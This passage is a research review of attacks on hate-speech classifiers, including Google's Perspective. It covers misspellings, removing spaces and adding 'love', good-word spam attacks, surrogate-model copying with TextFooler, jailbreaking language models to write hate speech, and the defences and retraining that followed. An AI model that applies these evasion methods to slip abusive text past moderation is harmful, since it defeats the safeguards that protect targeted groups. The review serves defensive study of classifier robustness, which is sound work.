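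For the remaining two changes, the team added between 10 and 50 harmless words after the hateful text, using either common English words or words typical of the harmless texts in the training data. Every hateful word keeps its normal spelling, so character-based models have no advantage here. In the experiment, they lost about a third of their F1.

### Scores before and after repair

The team's main repair was adversarial training, which adds altered examples to a classifier's training data. The first number in each table cell is the F1 on hateful texts after the change, and the second is the F1 after adversarial training.

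| Change | Character model (W) | CNN+GRU (T2) | Three-label word model (T1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Letters swapped | 0.60 → 0.71 | 0.27 → 0.67 | 0.30 → 0.42 |
| Digits for letters | 0.61 → 0.74 | 0.09 → 0.77 | 0.04 → 0.48 |
| Spaces added | 0.75 → 0.71 | 0.43 → 0.66 | 0.18 → 0.44 |
| Spaces removed | 0.54 → 0.75 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Common words added | 0.48 → 0.68 | 0.64 → 0.75 | 0.48 → 0.44 |
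| Typical harmless words added | 0.47 → 0.67 | 0.50 → 0.74 | 0.45 → 0.30 |

The team altered only hateful texts, so a two-label model kept the same false positives and its F1 fell because its recall fell. Suppose the CNN+GRU model trained on T2 had 76% precision and 76% recall before the changes. An F1 of 0.27 would then mean a recall of about 19%, so simple typos would let through about three quarters of the hateful tweets the model used to catch.

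Adversarial training worked best against digits substituted for letters, because the program always made the same replacements and the model had only one disguised form of each word to learn. Swapping letters can produce many versions of a long word, so training restored less of the lost performance. On T2, a spell-checker did about as well as adversarial training, raising the score to 0.68. On T3, it reached only 0.43, compared with 0.61 for adversarial training.

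After retraining, the CNN+GRU score on text with added spaces recovered from 0.43 to 0.66. Gröndahl and colleagues had expected retraining to help little, because a word of n letters can be split in n − 1 places. If each word is split once, a sentence of ten six-letter words has 5¹⁰ versions, or nearly 10 million. Retraining probably helped because the model can learn word fragments instead of whole sentences, and a six-letter word breaks into only ten different fragments.

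Retraining cannot help a word-based model when the spaces are gone, because each training text becomes a single new "word" that will probably never appear again. A simple fix for character-based models is to delete all spaces from every text, both in training and in use, so that it no longer matters where an evader puts them. This lowered the F1 of the two character models by at most about 3 points.

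Adversarial training was meant to protect against added words, but it lowered the three-label word model's scores on tweets containing them. With common words, which had barely affected this model before, the score fell from 0.48 to 0.44. With words typical of harmless tweets, it fell from 0.45 to 0.30. Gröndahl and colleagues attribute this to the imbalance in Davidson's data, where only 6% of tweets are hateful. If the developers add words to tweets of every kind, about 94% of the altered examples are not hateful, so the model can learn to treat the added words as a sign that a tweet isn't hateful.

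The imbalance can't be the whole explanation. The same 6% applied to a CNN+GRU model trained on the same tweets with two labels, yet retraining raised its score against common words from 0.04 to 0.38. That model's score was close to zero before retraining, so it had a lot of room to rise. The three-label model had lost only 2 points, so retraining could recover little and, if done poorly, could lower the score much further.

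Finally, the team removed all the spaces and added the word "love". Removing the spaces turns a whole sentence into one unknown word, so a single familiar word with harmless associations can decide the result. All five word-based models fell to an F1 of 0.01 or less, while both character models stayed above 0.5. The combination also lowered the scores that Google's Perspective gave to nine example sentences. The team chose not to release its code publicly.

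### From good words in spam to hate speech

Spammers were adding harmless words to their messages long before anyone tested this on hate speech classifiers. In 2005, Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, studied the technique on two kinds of filter, using about half a million emails that Hotmail users had labelled. One was a naive Bayes filter, the most popular kind at the time, which computes this sum over the words w in a message:

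log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(w | spam) / P(w | legitimate)]

The filter adds up a score for each word and blocks the message if the sum exceeds a threshold. A word that is more common in legitimate email than in spam has a negative score, even if it is unrelated to the rest of the message, so adding enough of these "good words" will get any sales pitch past the filter.

A spammer who could not test the filter had to add 112 well-chosen words to get half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes, and 149 for the other filter, a form of logistic regression. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because so many spammers had already used them. A spammer who could send test messages needed only 29 words for naive Bayes and 9 for the other filter, but finding them took more than 60,000 messages. A shorter search took 3,000 to 4,300 messages, but the spammer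 then needed 59 words for naive Bayes and 20 for the other filter.

Lowd and Meek found only one effective remedy, retraining the filter often. Before retraining, adding good words got between 63% and nearly all of the previously blocked spam past the filters. After retraining on altered messages, both filters blocked about as much as they had before the attack. But the spam in this test still used the old word lists, and they could only hope that operators would retrain faster than spammers found new words.

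Gröndahl and colleagues argue that this weakness arises because classifiers judge whether hateful or harmless material prevails in a text. Adding hateful material to a harmless text makes it hateful, but adding harmless words to hate speech usually leaves it hateful, and they argue that ordinary classification ignores this asymmetry. The team added in Aalto University's *How to evade hate speech filters with "love"* (2019), a summary for general readers, that more complex models would not solve the problem because it is built into probabilistic classification.

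The argument fits a logistic regression like Davidson's very well. If the weighted features of a text add up to 3, the model gives it a 95% probability of being hateful. Adding twelve words with a hypothetical weight of −0.25 each would lower the sum to 0 and the probability to 50%.

The claim is too strong to apply to all classifiers. A word that appears equally often in hateful and harmless training examples provides no evidence either way. Adversarial training can produce roughly that balance, which would explain why it worked so well on most of the two-label models. When words typical of harmless tweets were added, it raised the LSTM's score from 0.15 to 0.69, just below the original 0.70. An evader can look for words that the retraining did not include, but a defender can stay ahead for a while by expanding the training data.

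The presence of hateful material isn't quite the right test either, because a model that flagged all text containing it would remove posts that repeat hateful words to report or reject them. *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a set of targeted tests in Southeast Asian languages, includes sentences in which the writer explicitly negates a hateful statement, and the models it tested did poorly on them.

Gröndahl and colleagues suggested going back to keywords, because a word list ignores the rest of the text. Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2022) tested a word list in *On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers* and found that adding "love" had no effect on it. But even before the tweets were altered, the list caught only 54% of the offensive ones, compared with 61–69% for the four trained classifiers.

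### Added words and models that use context

Since transformers take context into account, they could learn that an insult followed by pleasantries is still an insult. In *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2019) tested BERT separately on disguised words and added text. Added text, the change that the Aalto team considered fundamental, lowered BERT's recall by only 3.6% on Wikipedia comments and 9.8% on tweets, while disguised words lowered it by 33% and 57%. Kurita and colleagues explain that disguising a word removes the evidence, whereas added text only dilutes it. The added-text test was fairly gentle, though, because it repeated harmless passages from the same comment.

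Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2023), in *No offence, Bert*, instead added words with strongly positive associations to one or two short insults until the score dropped below 0.5. Nine words were enough for almost all of the publicly available models they tested. One model needed 23, and another still gave a high score after 252 words, when its input was full. The models therefore differ widely, but a test on one or two insults doesn't measure how often the method works on real posts.

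Berezin and colleagues also tested a smaller version of BERT on a whole dataset of comments. Adding 50 words lowered its F1 on toxic comments only from 0.80 to 0.79, but adding 15 sentences lowered it to 0.44. Fluent text seems to be far more effective than a list of words, but the 15 sentences, of at least 100 characters each, would fill more than five ordinary tweets, and readers might well stop before the end or wonder why the text was there. Adversarial training restored the F1 in both cases, but a model trained on added words had a recall of only 68% on toxic comments with added sentences.

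Language models have a related problem with long texts. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) gave three small open models numbered lists of 20 to 200 sentences and asked which ones were harmful. When they kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, recall and precision on the harmful sentences fell. The models also tended to find harmful sentences more reliably near the beginning of the list.

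Even so, the models estimated fairly well what share of the sentences was harmful. Their errors came more from misidentifying which sentences were harmful than from judging the whole list by its majority, which might not matter to a moderation system that only has to detect whether a thread contains abuse. The three models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the lists were random sentences, not connected conversations. The experiment suggests a reason for platforms to check long threads in shorter pieces, but it doesn't show that a few friendly words would get a hateful post past a current system.

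### The same changes on later systems

*All You Need is "Leet"* (Kahu and Ahuja, 2025) is a class project whose references stop in 2019, so its results describe classifiers from around that time and do little to update the 2018 experiment. The two students altered 20,705 tweets and tested them on Perspective and on HateSonar, an open-source classifier trained on Davidson's data. They counted how many tweets moved out of the toxic category.

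Misspellings moved 31% of the tweets out of that category on Perspective and 21% on HateSonar. Removing spaces moved 80% and 48%. The most effective combination, which changed both spacing and letters, had a reported rate of 86.8% on Perspective, or 79.8% without the tweets for which the service returned no score. An operator could send unscored tweets to a human moderator, so they haven't necessarily escaped detection. For Perspective, the students also counted any score below 0.66 as an escape, although many operators might choose a lower threshold. They proposed a repair for each change but didn't test the repairs.

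Rusert and colleagues did test repairs. They applied versions of the Aalto team's changes to 240 offensive tweets and ran the altered tweets through two BERT systems (NULI and vradivchev), an ensemble of older neural networks (MIDAS), and Perspective. The table gives the percentage of offensive tweets that each system caught.

| Change | NULI | vradivchev | MIDAS | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
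| None | 61 | 69 | 66 | 68 |
| Spaces added | 67 | 61 | 15 | 66 |
| Spaces removed | 67 | 61 | 0 | 34 |
| "Love" added | 61 | 55 | 58 | 67 |
| Spaces removed, "love" added | 61 | 55 | 2 | 30 |

The combination that defeated every word-based model in 2018 had no effect on NULI. Rusert and colleagues credit word segmentation, which restores word boundaries before the classifier scores the text. Adding this step to MIDAS reduced its loss from the combined change from 64 points to 33. They also tried look-alike characters, which caused an average loss of 37 points across the systems. A program that converted these characters back to ordinary letters reduced the average loss to 7 points.

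Both NULI and vradivchev use BERT, so the difference between them probably comes from how they prepare the text. Vradivchev deletes very common words such as "the", which removes context and leaves shorter texts in which one added word may count for more. A cleaning step that looks harmless can therefore make a good model easier to evade. Developers can also train a model on disguised spellings. In the *SEAHateCheck* tests, this helped when the examples contained similar disguises, but the gains varied between models and languages.

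Rusert's team then designed an attack that these cleaning steps could not reverse. It replaces offensive words with others that Twitter users had apparently used to similar effect. To find these replacements, the team collected 13 million deleted tweets and kept the 8.5 million that its classifiers had not flagged, reasoning that users or human moderators had objected to many of them. The team used a surrogate model to help choose each replacement.

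The attack lowered the detection rate for offensive tweets by 11 to 46 percentage points, depending on the system and the version of the attack. On a second test set with about 3,000 offensive tweets, it fell by 33 to 69 points. But the replacements sometimes damaged the message. Human readers judged that 31 of 50 altered tweets kept their full meaning, 17 kept part of it and 2 lost it.

The attack also carried over from one classifier to another. When the team used NULI as the surrogate and chose words without using Perspective's scores, the altered tweets still lowered Perspective's catch rate by up to 34 points on the first test set and by 50 on the second. Someone with a published classifier can therefore develop an attack in private that greatly reduces the catch rate of a system they have never queried.

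Rusert and colleagues suggest regularly retraining classifiers on newly deleted posts that automated detection missed, though they did not test how much this would help. A platform could do this retraining better than an outsider because it knows which posts its moderators removed and why, while the researchers had to guess.

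## Google's Perspective service, 2017 to 2026: attacks in print and the repairs that followed

Perspective, which the Aalto team and Rusert's team both attacked, has an unusually long public record. Jigsaw opened it in February 2017, five months after Operation Google, and will close it on 31 December 2026. Since it opened, researchers have published ways to evade it and Jigsaw has changed the models. In one case, other researchers rescored the same altered sentences a year later.

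### What Perspective scored, and for whom

Perspective is an API that receives texts from other programs and returns scores. Its main score is for "toxicity", which Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines as rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness that is likely to make someone leave a conversation. This definition covers some speech that isn't hateful, such as swearing at a stranger, and may exclude a racist argument that is politely worded. Perspective also gives separate scores for insults, threats, profanity and "identity attacks", which is the category closest to hate speech.

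Jigsaw (2021) reported that Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day by February 2021. The New York Times used Perspective's scores to decide which comments its moderators saw first and to approve those most likely to pass. A comment altered to get a low score might therefore have been published sooner. FACEIT, a gaming platform, used the scores to issue warnings and bans, which players could appeal to a human moderator.

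Some publishers showed commenters a warning while they were still writing. In a controlled study with the newspaper company McClatchy, 40% of users changed their comment in response. OpenWeb, which runs comment sections, found that 44.7% of users who edited their language replaced or removed offensive words and 7.6% rewrote the whole comment. Jigsaw's announcement doesn't include what the remaining 48% did, but some of them may well have disguised the offending word. The warning gives angry commenters a chance to reconsider, but it also lets people check whether a disguised word escapes detection before they post.

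The language model developers Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have also used Perspective to measure how toxic their models' output is and to filter training data, according to Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023). In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied the service. Of these, 83 tested Perspective itself, 140 used it as a measuring instrument, and 18 were critiques.

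Open scoring made much of this research possible. Anyone, including an evader, could type a sentence into the demonstration page and see its score without Jigsaw's permission. Jigsaw also published training data, including about 2 million comments from a defunct commenting platform, which anyone could use to train a surrogate model. Perspective's scores could also be used to train one. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) describes an earlier project in which researchers sent Perspective unlabelled texts, trained a neural network on the scores, and used that network to search for misleading alterations.

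Jigsaw also kept the texts that clients sent for scoring, unless the client opted out, and had people label some of them for training. A disguised insult that a newspaper submitted could therefore become a training example for the next model.

### Nine sentences in 2017

Perspective's demonstration site opened on 23 February 2017, according to the University of Washington, and four of the university's engineers tried to fool it the next day. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) took nine sample sentences from the site, most of them insults aimed at political opponents, and altered the offensive words by hand. They repeated or swapped letters, put dots inside words or spaced the letters out. The sentences' toxicity scores fell from between 79% and 91% to between 2% and 20%.

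Hosseini and colleagues could see only the scores, and they did not try to find the most effective alteration for each word. Perspective was somewhat robust to random changes, so an evader would have had to try a few misspellings and watch the score. An alteration that worked in one sentence usually worked in another, and the team pointed out that an evader could build a dictionary of successful alterations. People who had never tested anything could then use it, which is a reason to worry more about publishing a list of working examples than about publishing the general finding that misspellings lower the score.

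False alarms were just as easy to produce. When the team negated the insults, for instance changing "It's stupid and wrong" to "It's not stupid and wrong", the scores stayed between 65% and 84%. Jigsaw could have caught more disguised insults by raising the score of anything that resembled an insult, but that would have made the false alarms worse.

A journalist who tried the service on the same day found that it also gave low scores to hateful text containing no disguised words. In MIT Technology Review's *It’s Easy to Slip Toxic Language Past Alphabet’s Toxic-Comment Detector* (2017), a neo-Nazi number code scored 5%, and a flat denial of the Holocaust scored 21%. Perspective had learned to react to particular words and phrases, and neither example contained any that it associated with abuse.

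CJ Adams, who managed the project at Jigsaw, welcomed the Washington paper and conceded that Perspective would detect only patterns similar to toxic examples it had already seen. In Engadget's *Typos are kryptonite to Alphabet's anti-trolling API* (2017), he also invited researchers to submit corrections, which Jigsaw would use to improve the model. Hosseini and colleagues had noticed that people could abuse this feedback feature by submitting false corrections to teach Perspective that certain insults were acceptable. The organisers of Operation Google had hoped to do roughly the same to Perspective's predecessor.

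Hosseini's team suggested three defences and found problems with the first two. Adversarial training would help, but nobody could train a model on every variant of every word. A spell-checker would undo many disguises but might cause more false alarms. The third defence was to block users temporarily after several failed attempts. This could slow down someone experimenting in a newspaper's comment section, but not someone who experimented on Perspective's public page and posted only the version that worked.

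### The same sentences in 2018

In 2018, Gröndahl and colleagues ran the nine sentences through Perspective again, with and without the published alterations. They then tried their own alteration, deleting spaces and adding the word "love". The table shows four of the sentences and the average for all nine, with Hosseini's percentages converted to the same scale.

| Sentence | Original, 2017 | Original, 2018 | Altered, 2017 | Altered, 2018 | Spaces removed, "love" added, 2018 |
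|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change, ending "you're an idiot" | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| "They're stupid, it's getting warmer" | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| "It's stupid and wrong" | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| "If they voted for Hilary they are idiots" | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Average of all nine | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.34 |

In 2017, the alterations lowered the average score by 0.72. A year later they lowered it by only 0.22, and eight of the nine altered sentences scored above 0.5. Most of the published examples would by then have been much less useful to anyone who copied them.

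An operator can produce this kind of improvement by patching or repairing the classifier. A patch deals with the published examples, for instance by adding those exact spellings to the training data, while a repair also works on new words disguised in the same way. The scores don't quite fit the simplest version of either. If Jigsaw had only trained Perspective on the nine altered sentences, the second one should have scored well above 0.38. If Jigsaw had added a step that deleted dots inside words, that sentence, altered with a single dot, should have scored the same as the original. The unaltered sentences also scored higher than before, so Jigsaw had probably retrained the whole model on more varied data.

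Nine familiar sentences cannot settle the matter, though, and fresh ones make a better test. *HateCheck* (2020), a set of 3,728 short test cases for English hate speech classifiers, includes 133 hateful sentences in which two neighbouring letters are swapped. The tested models' accuracy on these ranged from 11% to 89%, so some developers had evidently dealt with this kind of misspelling far better than others.

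The combined change brought all nine sentences below 0.40, the threshold under which Perspective labelled a text unlikely to be toxic. Eight of the nine scored exactly 0.35 or 0.37, although they contained different insults and varied in length. Hosseini and colleagues had found that Perspective gave most random strings of letters a score of about 0.34. The 2018 model probably processed the joined-up sentences as random strings too, and gave them something close to its default score. Jigsaw had trained Perspective to recognise more misspellings, but it still depended on recognising words.

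In tests that Rusert's team published in 2022, removing the spaces from offensive tweets still halved the share that Perspective caught.

### A model that reads characters

*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes Jigsaw's rebuilt model, a single model for many languages that reads text as a sequence of bytes, the units in which computers store characters. An English letter takes one byte, while characters in many other scripts take two or three. There are only 256 possible bytes, so the model's vocabulary can include all of them. It can therefore process a misspelled word, a run of words without spaces or an emoji without having to recognise words or replace anything with a placeholder.

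Single bytes carry little meaning, so the model has to learn how to group them. At each position i in the text, it considers blocks of one, two, three and four bytes. Each block is represented by a row of numbers, X_{b,i}, where b is the length of the block, and a small network gives each block a score, p_{b,i}. The model turns the four scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses the weights to mix the blocks:

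P_{b,i} = e^{p_{b,i}} / (e^{p_{1,i}} + e^{p_{2,i}} + e^{p_{3,i}} + e^{p_{4,i}})

X̂_i = P_{1,i}X_{1,i} + P_{2,i}X_{2,i} + P_{3,i}X_{3,i} + P_{4,i}X_{4,i}

A transformer then processes the mixed sequence as usual. The model learns the scoring network with the rest of its parameters, so it can find groupings that help it detect abuse, whereas a conventional model uses a vocabulary its developers fixed in advance.

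Jigsaw first trained the model to fill in missing stretches of text in web pages and about 4.6 billion comments and messages, then trained it on 38 million labelled records, most of them in English.

Lees and colleagues cite the Aalto paper to explain why they tested the model on disguised text. This is one of the few places where a company's own testing can be traced to a published attack. They took English comments and gave each letter a set chance of being replaced with something a person could still read as that letter. They raised that chance from 0 to 50% in steps of 10 points and compared the smaller of their two new models with the old Perspective and two other multilingual models. None of the models had extra training for this test.

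All four models did about equally well on unaltered comments. The new model did best at every level of disguise, though its performance also fell as more letters changed. The team then trained it further on comments with 30% of their letters replaced, and it recovered completely, to an AUC-ROC of 86.0. AUC-ROC is the probability, here as a percentage, that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. The best available comparison, mT5-small, reached 84.5 after the same training, still 2.1 points below its score on unaltered comments.

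These results support the case for reading bytes, but the test was easier than a real attack. The program replaced letters at random in both toxic and acceptable comments, whereas an evader changes only the words that matter. AUC-ROC measures only how well a model ranks comments, not how many toxic ones would fall below a platform's threshold. Lees and colleagues caution that their altered comments do not represent realistic attacks. They did not test the combination of removing spaces and adding "love" that had worked in 2018.

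Reading text as bytes also did little to help detect abuse that contains no disguised words. On a set of comments with veiled insults and other covert toxicity, the larger new model had an AUC-ROC of only 0.607, where guessing gives 0.5, even after further training on examples of that kind. The journalist's 2017 example of Holocaust denial belongs with these harder cases.

### Speed, cost and the languages that got the new model

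Byte-level models need a lot of computation because a sentence contains several times more bytes than words, and a transformer processes each item in the sequence. Lees and colleagues reduced the computation by merging neighbouring positions, which halved the sequence length, and by removing the part of the network that generates text, since Perspective only needs a score. An ordinary byte-level model completed 18.3 training steps per second on 64 of Google's specialised chips. The first change raised this to 26.5 and the second to 32.9. The resulting model had 102 million parameters.

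Jigsaw deployed the larger, more accurate version, which had 268 million parameters and typically responded in about 200 milliseconds. In a load test, the smaller version responded in 45 milliseconds while handling 1,000 requests a second on a single chip. Perspective received 500 million requests a day in 2021, or about 5,800 a second, so six chips running the smaller version could in theory have handled the average load, though not the peaks. Cost alone probably didn't prevent Jigsaw from using the new design everywhere.

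Jigsaw did not use the new model for every language, at least at first. The launch on 9 December 2021 covered ten languages that Perspective had not supported before, including Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Korean. English, French, German, Spanish and three other languages stayed on the older models. English users could get the new model only through a separate experimental score, even though published attacks and Jigsaw's own test on disguised text were in English. Lees and colleagues wrote that they planned to move the remaining languages over time.

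*Perturbations in the Wild* (2022) appeared a month after the Jigsaw paper, but it tested the ordinary English service and so provides little evidence about the rebuild. It used disguised spellings collected from text that people had written. Perspective's precision was 0.95 on clean sentences, 0.90 when a quarter of each sentence was disguised and 0.82 when half was. It did better than a BERT classifier that the researchers had trained. Against their strongest attack, which used deliberately chosen disguises, precision fell to 0.12. The 0.90 and 0.82 figures are averages over random disguises, so they can greatly understate what a determined evader might achieve.

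### Updates without version numbers

Outsiders have struggled to find out which weaknesses Jigsaw repaired, because Perspective's scores could change without notice. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence beginnings that developers use to test language models. Perspective rated 21,744 of them toxic when researchers scored them before September 2020, but only 11,676 when Pozzobon's team scored them again in February 2023. About 10,000 had moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 the other way.

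The scores could also shift within months. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of another team's recently published method for making language models less toxic, and the method's main toxicity figure fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. They found no announcement that would explain the difference. Jigsaw ran a mailing list for updates but warned that it could not announce every one. Hartmann and colleagues add that users could not request a particular version of the model and had no log of changes.

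Before-and-after comparisons can mislead evasion researchers because Perspective's scores for unaltered text can change too. Suppose an altered insult scored 0.60 in 2020 and 0.40 in 2023. The score of the unaltered insult may have fallen by just as much, in which case Perspective had not become easier to fool. Gröndahl and colleagues avoided this problem by rescoring the original sentences along with the altered ones. Researchers also need to score acceptable texts on the same day, since a model that scores everything higher will seem to have been repaired. The 2018 version often gave acceptable texts high scores. For example, adding a swear word to "I love you" raised the sentence's score from 0.02 to 0.77.

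In *Critical Perspectives* (2023), Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins built a new benchmark in response to the claims Lees and colleagues had made for the updated model, and found "troubling shortcomings" in several categories of toxic language. But the English service had still been using the older model a year earlier, and without version numbers it is hard to tell whether these were failures of the new model or the old one. Some problems seem to have persisted through every version. In February 2026, nine years after Hosseini's team added "not" to its sample sentences, *Not-in-Perspective* proposed ways to protect the service against negation.

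Keeping updates quiet can be defended on security grounds, because evaders could learn from a detailed log which tricks had stopped working and, by omission, which ones might still work. Jigsaw also had good reason to retrain often, because slurs and coded language keep changing. But a version number and a date would have revealed very little, and they would have let researchers see that two results came from different models, which is most of what they needed to know. Hartmann and colleagues make a citable version number the first of ten requirements for any replacement.

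### The closure

A GitHub post in *Add Perspective API* (qixils, 2026) shows that Jigsaw had told its users about the closure by 8 January. In *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw attributes the closure to evolving AI capabilities and lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind. It stopped taking new users in February and is offering no help with moving to another service. Researchers kept testing Perspective in the meantime, including with language models that automatically reword hateful texts.

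Hartmann and colleagues have preserved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets, releasing them with identifiers in place of the texts. Researchers will be able to use the scores to compare new classifiers with Perspective, but not to test new ways of disguising text, because the archive covers only texts submitted before the closure. Unless Jigsaw releases the models, as Hartmann and colleagues have asked, nobody outside the company will be able to establish which of the published weaknesses it repaired, or when.

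Some of those weaknesses may remain after the service closes. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on datasets that Jigsaw published for its public competitions, and its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the writer's tone or intent. Its weights are fixed, so researchers can repeat an old test on the same model. OpenAI's free moderation service is closer to what publishers are losing. Hartmann and colleagues point out that users reach it through a single name ending in "latest", and that OpenAI can change the model behind that name. Anyone who reruns a published attack there may therefore again be unable to tell what changed.

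## HateBench and its 2026 replication: automated rewording and copied detectors

In 2017, Hosseini's team fooled Perspective by altering nine sentences by hand and checking the scores. Software can now repeat this process hundreds of times. In *HATEBENCH*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how well this works against three classifiers, and then used local copies of the classifiers to refine the changes. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments with new samples and a newer OpenAI model.

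### Hate speech written by language models

Shen's team asked six language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to write about 34 groups defined by traits such as race, religion, gender or disability. Half of the prompts asked for negative text and half for positive or neutral text. The team ran each prompt with and without jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to bypass a model's safety training. Two authors labelled each of the 11,016 texts, and a third settled disagreements. After the team removed refusals, 3,641 hateful and 4,197 acceptable texts remained. Jailbroken models wrote 3,301 of the hateful texts.

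The team ran these texts through eight classifiers: Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service, two versions of Detoxify and four other open models. TweetHate, an open model trained on tweets, had the highest F1 at 0.864, followed by OpenAI's service at 0.852. Perspective scored 0.821. All eight did worse on comments written by people, where TweetHate scored 0.742 and OpenAI's service 0.632. The evasion experiments therefore began with texts that were easier to detect than comments written by people.

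Perspective's F1 was 0.878 on texts from GPT-3.5 but only 0.621 on texts from GPT-4. Shen and colleagues conclude that classifiers have difficulty identifying hate speech from newer models. But 53% of GPT-4's acceptable texts contained swearing, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's, and Perspective's accuracy on acceptable texts fell from 0.815 to 0.463. Much of the decline therefore came from Perspective wrongly flagging acceptable texts that contained swearing.

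When Becker's team ran the same prompts again, GPT-4 and two newer OpenAI models wrote no hate speech, even with the jailbreaks. GPT-3.5 wrote less than half as much as before. A smaller open model the team had added wrote the most, so the safeguards have improved mainly in some companies' products.

### Rewording with the score as a guide

For the first simulated campaign, Shen's team took 120 hateful texts that Perspective, OpenAI's service and TweetHate had all flagged, and ran them through five existing rewording programs. Four of them find the words that most affect the score and change those, using misspellings, near-synonyms or both. The fifth uses a small language model to paraphrase the whole text. All five need only black-box access.

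The most effective program, TextFooler, replaces words with near-synonyms that fit the sentence. Its attack success rate was 96.6% on Perspective, 97.4% on OpenAI's service and 97.5% on TweetHate, and it needed an average of 207 to 329 queries per text. DeepWordBug, which only misspells words, was the least effective on average, but succeeded on 73% to 78% of the texts.

An attack counts as successful here if the score falls below the threshold, even when the new text is harmless. A program that turned an insult into a compliment would do very well. The researchers therefore checked 450 reworded texts by hand, 30 for each combination of program and classifier, to see whether they were still hateful and still attacked the same group. Multiplying the two rates gives a rough estimate of how often a program produced a real evasion:

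real evasion rate ≈ attack success rate × share of reworded texts still hateful towards the same group

In the table, the first number in each cell is the attack success rate and the second is this estimate.

| Type of rewording | Perspective | OpenAI, older model | TweetHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings (DeepWordBug) | 78% → 59% | 73% → 64% | 76% → 61% |
| Misspellings and synonyms (TextBugger) | 85% → 72% | 83% → 74% | 78% → 78% |
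| Synonyms from a dictionary (PWWS) | 93% → 67% | 90% → 75% | 88% → 68% |
| Synonyms that fit the sentence (TextFooler) | 97% → 71% | 97% → 90% | 98% → 84% |
| TextFooler, leaving group names alone | 85% → 81% | 96% → 92% | 95% → 95% |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 82% → 29% | 94% → 42% | 83% → 33% |

Paraphrasing looks much less dangerous after this correction, because most of the paraphrases had lost the hatred or the target. TextFooler's rate on Perspective drops from 97% to 71% for a related reason. Names of groups are among the words that influence these classifiers most, so replacing them lowers the score quickly. But the new text may no longer attack anyone in particular, in which case the classifier is right to let it through.

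Shen's team then ran TextFooler again without letting it change words that refer to groups. Fewer texts escaped detection, but at least 95% of those the team checked were still hateful towards the same group. By the rough estimate above, the restricted run produced more real evasions than the unrestricted one on all three classifiers, although the gap on OpenAI's service is narrow and the hand-checked samples are too small to make it reliable.

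The constrained attack is also a fairer way to compare classifiers. Without the constraint, a better classifier can look worse because it correctly accepts texts from which the program has removed the target.

### Practising on a copy

A program that rewords a text by trial and error sends the classifier hundreds of nearly identical versions. An operator can limit how many texts each user submits, or watch for bursts of similar ones, as Shen and colleagues recommend. An evader can get round both measures by submitting a varied collection of texts once to train a surrogate model, then doing all the trial and error on the surrogate, so that the operator sees only the finished text.

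Shen's team built its surrogates from BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, using a balanced collection of 7,282 texts. The surrogates agreed with the real classifiers on 93% to 96% of the fifth of the texts set aside for testing. TextFooler then reworded the 120 hateful texts to get them past the surrogate, and succeeded with at least 95% of them. Far fewer got past the real classifier. With RoBERTa as the surrogate, 47% escaped Perspective, 33% OpenAI's service and 50% TweetHate. With BERT, the rates were between 21% and 38%.

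High agreement between the copied detector and the original did not lead to equally high attack success, probably because most ordinary texts score well above or below the threshold, where even a rough copy usually matches the original. The rewording program stops as soon as a text falls below the copy's threshold, and the two detectors are most likely to disagree on texts that close to it.

The surrogates may also have had an unfair advantage because their training collection included all the hateful texts in the dataset. They had probably been trained on most of the 120 texts used in the attack, so an evader with different material might do worse.

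The paper's main efficiency figure, a 13- to 21-fold gain, measures the time needed to reword one text. TextFooler took 37.9 seconds per text when it queried Perspective and 60.8 seconds with OpenAI's service, but less than 3 seconds with a RoBERTa surrogate of either. Fewer of the texts reworded with a surrogate evaded the real detector, so the gain in successful texts per second was closer to sevenfold. TweetHate, which the team ran on its own hardware, showed no gain, with rewording taking 1.75 seconds per text on the real model and 2.04 on the surrogate. The speed-up therefore came mostly from not having to wait for a remote service.

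Using a surrogate, a copy of the detector, saves an evader more time when the operator limits how fast users can send requests. Becker's team used the free version of Perspective, which allowed one request per second, and TextFooler needed 321 seconds per text. On a surrogate it needed about 4 seconds. For 120 texts, that is nearly 11 hours compared with 8 minutes. Collecting 7,282 answers to build the surrogate would add about two hours at one per second, but the evader has to do this only once.

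To prevent copying, an operator would have to limit the total number of texts a user can submit, including varied and innocent ones. This is difficult for a service whose customers are publishers with thousands of comments to check. Such a limit would still help, because surrogates trained on fewer texts are less effective. When a surrogate of TweetHate was trained on only 100 texts, 23% of the texts reworded with it evaded the real model, compared with 50% when it was trained on the full collection. Becker and colleagues found that small collections were much less useful against OpenAI's newer model than against the other two classifiers.

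### The replication

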